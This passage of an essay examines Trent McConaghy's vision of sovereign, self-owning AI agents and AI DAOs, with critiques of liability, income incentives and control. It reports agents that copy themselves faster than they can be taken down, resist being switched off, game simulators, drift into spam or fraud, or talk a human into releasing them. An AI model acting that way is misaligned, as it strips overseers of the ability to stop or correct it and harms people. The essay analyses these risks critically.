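McConaghy then moves the bot's logic into a smart contract. He calls this stage Predictoor.sol and Trader.sol, using the file extension for Ethereum contract code. Such a bot would keep working even if its author's computer broke down. But a contract runs only when somebody sends it a transaction, so the bot would have to pay someone to trigger it every five minutes. It also can't look up a price by itself, and a serious machine-learning model would be expensive to run because several computers repeat each of the contract's calculations. The contract would need either a very simple model or one that runs elsewhere and supplies a proof of its computation. Trader.sol would also have to use a blockchain-based exchange, because a contract can't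 open an account at Binance. The bots Ocean published didn't reach this stage, since they run on their operators' computers.

The next stage in the slides is "No more owner; agent keeps the $." This takes little extra code. The programmer leaves out the owner's withdrawal function and gives up the right to change the contract. If the agent runs outside the blockchain, an enclave can generate the agent's keys so that nobody sees them.

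It is harder for the agent to pay its own way. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-funding agent as one for which, over some period,

expected revenue ≥ model costs + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

A predictoor would also need a reserve, because no owner would replace its stake after a bad week. Predictoor's last subsidy was 100 USDC a week, or about $14 a day, for all the bots on all the feeds. Qu and colleagues cite a language model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $24 a day, so one agent using it would have cost more than the entire subsidy. A small statistical model costs much less, but an agent using one would still have needed paying subscribers or a steady supply of losing bots.

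In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long, citing a 2.5% success rate on realistic freelance projects. That figure dates from 2025, and models have improved a lot since, so agents' ability to do paid work is now less in doubt than their ability to do it at a profit without help.

In *bci/acc*, his slides on brain-computer interfaces, McConaghy calls Predictoor's feeds already "sovereign" because he considers any contract sovereign if nobody governs it. He has a point, since nobody has to approve a payout. But the contracts still depend on Ocean's price reports, and they pass the money on instead of keeping it.

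The next step after single agents is swarms. To work together without their owners, agents need ways to find, recognise and pay one another. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes one such tool, the ERC-8004 standard, which gives an agent an identity and reputation it can take from one service to another. Predictoor's bots already form a crowd, but they have owners and affect one another only through the betting pool.

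Qu and colleagues instead divide the path by what could stop the agent. A level 1 agent stops when its sponsor stops paying. At level 2 it pays its own bills but depends on a particular host. At level 3 it copies itself to new servers faster than anyone can take the copies down, and at level 4 it also rewrites its own code as conditions change. By these criteria, an ownerless agent living on a grant hasn't reached level 2, although McConaghy would call it sovereign, while an agent that covers its costs and sends the surplus to its developer has reached level 2 without being sovereign in his sense. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to come first, which seems right because few people will give up the profits from an agent they built.

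### The AI DAO essays

In 2016, before he founded Ocean, McConaghy wrote a series of essays on "AI DAOs". A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, keeps its funds in smart contracts, and its token holders usually vote on decisions. McConaghy defined an AI DAO as an AI that owns itself and that nobody can turn off. Aragon's *The Future of DAOs is Powered by AI* quotes his reasoning that the AI gets "its missing link: resources" and the DAO gets the ability to make its own decisions.

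He proposed three ways to build one. Bots could vote on behalf of a DAO's token holders, an AI could run the central contract, or many simple agents could produce complex behaviour together, as ants do. The first bot could simply vote yes to everything, and later bots could gradually become more sophisticated.

His main example was ArtDAO, a program that generates a picture, records its authorship on a blockchain, sells copies and uses the income to make more pictures. DataRobot's *blockchain and the end of humanity*, an account by someone who heard him speak, reports that he expected such systems to produce AI millionaires. The nearest real example may be Botto, an "autonomous AI artist" that has made millions from its work, as Weiss (2026) reported in *Fortune*. But a DAO of human members manages Botto, so people still have a say in what it does.

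McConaghy also described the dangers. The DAO, the largest DAO of the time, held about $150 million. If all its members handed their votes to bots, he wrote, AI would be managing that money and nobody could turn it off. Aragon quotes a prediction that people might one day own nothing and rent everything from AI DAOs.

His essay "Nature 2.0" (dated 6 June 2018 by BIEN, a network that promotes basic income) gives the hopeful version. In the P2P Foundation's excerpts, a self-owning car earns fares, pays for its fuel and repairs, and sends the profit to a fund that gives everyone an equal income. Trucks, roads and power grids do the same. McConaghy still warns that people could accidentally hand all control to the bots.

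The plan for a basic income has an economic weakness. If anyone can launch a self-owning car, competition will push fares down towards the cost of running it, which would benefit passengers but leave little profit to share. The fund would get large sums only from machines with some protection from competition, such as a power grid, and people would then be funding their own basic income through their electricity bills.

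A self-owning car would also need things that code can't supply, such as insurance and the legal right to own property and hire a mechanic. For rivers and forests, McConaghy points to governments and courts that have given natural features legal rights, and proposes replacing their human stewards with AI and a blockchain wallet. The art collective terra0 proposed something similar in 2016. As Elysian Press' *a self governing forest by terra0* explains, the forest would own its land, decide how much timber to sell and buy more land with the proceeds. Satellite images can help it decide how much to cut, but somebody still has to define what is good for the forest, since a program that maximises its acreage might turn it into a timber plantation.

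### WT3

WT3, a trading bot that Oasis launched in 2025, was the closest thing to a sovereign agent among Predictoor's customers. According to Oasis Protocol Foundation's *Introducing WT3*, the foundation gave it $100,000 and planned for it to use Predictoor's predictions. It trades hourly on Hyperliquid, a blockchain-based exchange. The bot runs in an enclave that generates the keys to its money, so its developers can't read the keys and take the money.

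iTiger's *Oasis Protocol unveils verifiable AI agents for crypto trading* gives 29 April as the date when trading would begin. Half of the returns were to go towards buying ROSE tokens and destroying them, which benefits the remaining holders by reducing the supply. WT3 therefore had beneficiaries, even if it had no owner in the usual sense, and it would not keep all its earnings.

Even with the keys hidden, whoever deploys the bot may still control the money. Oasis Protocol's code page for the project, *WT3 (Wolf of Trading Tokens in TEE)*, includes instructions for deployers to build and update the bot. Unless they give up the right to update it, they could presumably install a version that changes the strategy or sends the funds elsewhere. An enclave can prove which program is running, so outsiders might notice the switch, though perhaps too late. They can't read WT3's main strategy, which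 is encrypted.

Neither the announcement nor the code page gives WT3's returns, and Ocean Protocol's half-year update advertised the bot without giving them. Even good returns would have been hard to attribute to Predictoor, because WT3 automatically switches to an example strategy when the main one is unavailable. The example strategy uses standard indicators calculated from past prices. To show that the feeds helped, Oasis would need to publish which strategy made each trade and what the main strategy would have earned without Predictoor.

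### Who pays, and who can stop it

WT3's code page disclaims responsibility for any losses. The disclaimer matters little while the bot is trading a foundation's grant, but Oasis planned to let users stake money in it later. If a fully ownerless agent loses its own money, no investor loses anything. It is harder to deal with an agent that harms somebody else, for example by taking payment for work it doesn't deliver or, if it is a car, by running over a cyclist. The victim could claim at most what is in the agent's wallet and might not be able to get even that. A private key lets an agent control money but doesn't make it the legal owner, and *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that agents today can't enter contracts or answer for their actions in any meaningful way.

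When software causes harm, courts normally seek to hold its developer or operator responsible. Qu and colleagues think this will become harder as agents copy and modify themselves. They suggest a limited legal status, similar to a company's, under which a court could fine an agent or require it to carry insurance. The people who launched the agent or profited from it would remain liable, so that they couldn't use it to avoid responsibility. McConaghy also expected legal recognition, but his 2016 essays presented it mainly as a way for AIs to hold copyright and pay tax. If an agent's wallet is empty, legal recognition alone won't compensate the people it harmed. Insurance would compensate them, but an insurer would probably want the power to stop the agent, which would make it less sovereign.

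McConaghy thinks nobody could stop such an agent. In an early 2024 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 222*), he compared a decentralised AI to Bitcoin, which nobody can unplug because tens of thousands of computers run it. The comparison is weaker for large AI models, because an ordinary computer can run a Bitcoin node but the most capable models need racks of specialised chips, whose owners can switch them off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes automation from autonomy, since a wallet lets an agent pay without asking permission but the operators of its model and servers can still shut it down. An agent that saves in USDC could also lose access to its money, because the company that issues USDC can freeze the coins in a wallet.

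Even contracts that nobody owns can be stopped in extreme cases. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO's code and drained more than $50 million. A 2018 post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law's blog uses the case to argue that people find it hard to take back control from a DAO, and notes that some purists opposed any rescue because the attacker had only done what the code allowed. It took a loss on that scale to persuade most of Ethereum's operators to change the ledger and return the money, and the dissenters kept the old ledger running as a separate currency.

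Most agents with wallets still have someone in charge. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a "principal" typically holds the owner keys, sets the goal and collects the surplus. The paper also considers what happens after the principal dies. If the owner dies without passing on the keys and the agent keeps covering its costs, it could become ownerless without anyone deciding that it should.

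An agent that spends money for a user avoids many of these problems. The user sets its purpose and budget, can cancel its access and can be held responsible for what it does. Such an agent doesn't need to own anything, because payment systems such as Google's AP2 let software make payments that a person has authorised. Nearly all the convenience comes from automating the payment. Removing the owner mainly makes the agent harder to stop, which is useful when a developer might be dishonest or a censor might intervene, but not when the agent itself might do harm.

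### Income as a score

The owner of a useless bot eventually turns it off, but an agent with no owner keeps running as long as it can pay its bills. Income is not a reliable test of whether an agent should keep running, because agents can also earn money in ways that don't serve people.

Early examples are not encouraging. Qu and colleagues say that most self-funding agents so far have relied on a single source of income, typically issuing "meme coins", tokens that people buy largely as a joke or a gamble. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* reports that researchers saw agents exploiting the rules of Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 where agents issue tokens and breed successors. The forum post *ode to tunnel vision* cites a total market value of $10 billion for decentralised agents in December 2024, but this reflects what speculators thought the tokens were worth and is little evidence that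 the agents had done anything useful. Qu and colleagues also warn that an agent looking for revenue may drift into spam or fraud if these pay better.

Predictoor's payouts are an imperfect test as well. A bot could earn money from less accurate bots and Ocean's subsidy without helping a trader. In "Nature 2.0", McConaghy's answer is to give the profits to the public. This would spread the money more fairly, but a machine could still earn it by doing harm.

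McConaghy had faced a similar problem in his doctoral research, when the circuit-design program exploited flaws in its simulator. His remedy was to limit the search to building blocks that were bound to make a sensible circuit. He explained on the Mindplex Podcast that this worked like a grammar, with transistors and resistors as the words and textbook rules for combining them into larger blocks. The rules allowed about 100,000 circuit layouts. The program searched these for the best trade-offs, such as between low power use and high bandwidth, and found layouts that nobody had seen before.

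The same approach could make an ownerless predictoor safer. Its contract might allow it only to stake on "up" or "down", claim payouts and pay for computing. It could still lose all its money, but it couldn't send spam or hire anyone. This works because a predictoor needs few actions. An agent that looks for any profitable work on the internet needs many more, and no textbook lists all the acceptable ways to earn money.

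Engineers using the circuit software from McConaghy's first company kept rejecting designs for reasons that the simulator missed, he said on The Jim Rutt Show, so the company gave them more control over the program. That experience is an argument for keeping a person involved, but a sovereign agent is meant to operate without one.

### Prediction as a route to general AI

McConaghy's plan also depends on agents becoming much more capable, and he thinks prediction markets could help. He told Goertzel on the Mindplex Podcast in autumn 2024 that prediction is the essence of intelligence, though an AI may also need some ability to act. He pointed out that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word. He also borrowed an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, in which a model has to make sense of all the clues in a detective novel to predict the culprit at the end.

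On this view, a market for enough predictions would produce powerful AI as a by-product. McConaghy's example was his planet-wide weather model. His Foresight Institute profile says that Predictoor will "unlock vastly more powerful AI, backed by ground-truth physics". He admitted that a weather model wouldn't answer questions as ChatGPT does, so "superintelligent" is a loose description of it. The scale is also a problem, because hourly predictions for his 3.5 billion feeds would need 84 billion results a day, over two million times the Sapphire blockchain's daily transactions in early 2025. Somebody would also have to measure the weather in every square kilometre, including the oceans, to know who had won.

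McConaghy said "prediction is all you need" because he expected payment for predictions to draw in the rest of the supply chain. This is plausible when the payments are large, but Predictoor's sales were too small to fund much research.

Goertzel's suggestion that AI agents use the game to choose between methods came from his work on Hyperon, a framework that combines several kinds of AI. Such a system constantly has to choose what to do next, such as whether to search the web or ask a language model, and it could pay the bots that picked the better method. McConaghy suggested that 20 bots might submit answers within three seconds, with the confident ones staking $2 or $20 and the others perhaps 10 cents. The system would try the chosen tool about ten seconds later, then pay the bots that had recommended it if it helped and slash their stakes if it didn't. Goertzel would leave small, quick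 decisions to a single machine and use the market for expensive ones.

This is harder to settle than a bet on bitcoin. If the system chooses a web search, nobody learns whether the language model would have done better, so there is no fair way to pay or slash the bots that recommended the search. The system could find out by sometimes choosing at random, but then it would deliberately take some bad advice. The system also needs an impartial judge of whether a tool helped. If the AI that pays for the advice is also the judge, it can save money by rating good advice as useless.

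### Competing with machines that own themselves

McConaghy told Rutt that AI far more intelligent than people might be only three to ten years away, and that it might care as little about our rights as we do about those of ants. In *bci/acc* he rejects the usual responses. Slowing AI development fails if even one developer carries on, and a confined AI could persuade a gullible human to release it. He finds letting everyone build powerful AI more attractive, but it doesn't stop AI from overtaking people.

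He would instead make people more capable by speeding up the development of brain-computer interfaces. The "acc" in bci/acc stands for accelerationism, the view that technology should advance faster. People might start with headsets for silent messaging and later choose implants that carry more data. The attached computer would be weak at first so that the brain could train it with constant feedback. As the connection improved, the computer could become more powerful while remaining part of the person. McConaghy hopes that someone near death could eventually leave the biological brain behind and continue on the computer alone.

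McConaghy reconciles self-owning AI with human survival by hoping that people can become the agents' equals, since he doesn't expect them to keep control of sovereign agents. In his slides, he predicts a mixture of "sovereign general intelligences", some of which began as software and some as people. Blockchains would let people hold the keys to their own thoughts, as they now hold the keys to their tokens.

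Rutt asked whether a hostile AI could use the interface to hack the brain. McConaghy replied that the attached computer would be in much closer contact with its owner than with the outside world, and that if it really was part of the person, it hacking them would make no sense. He conceded that it might only pretend to be part of them. *We have to Upgrade*, an online discussion, raises the further objection that human thinking speed is a bigger bottleneck than the connection, in which case a faster link would help little.

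Rutt also doubted that an AI tied to a human brain could keep up with one that wasn't. McConaghy agreed that this was an open question and put his hope in people's head start, since they control nearly all the world's resources today. But sovereign agents would reduce that advantage, because people would not control the money the agents earned and kept.
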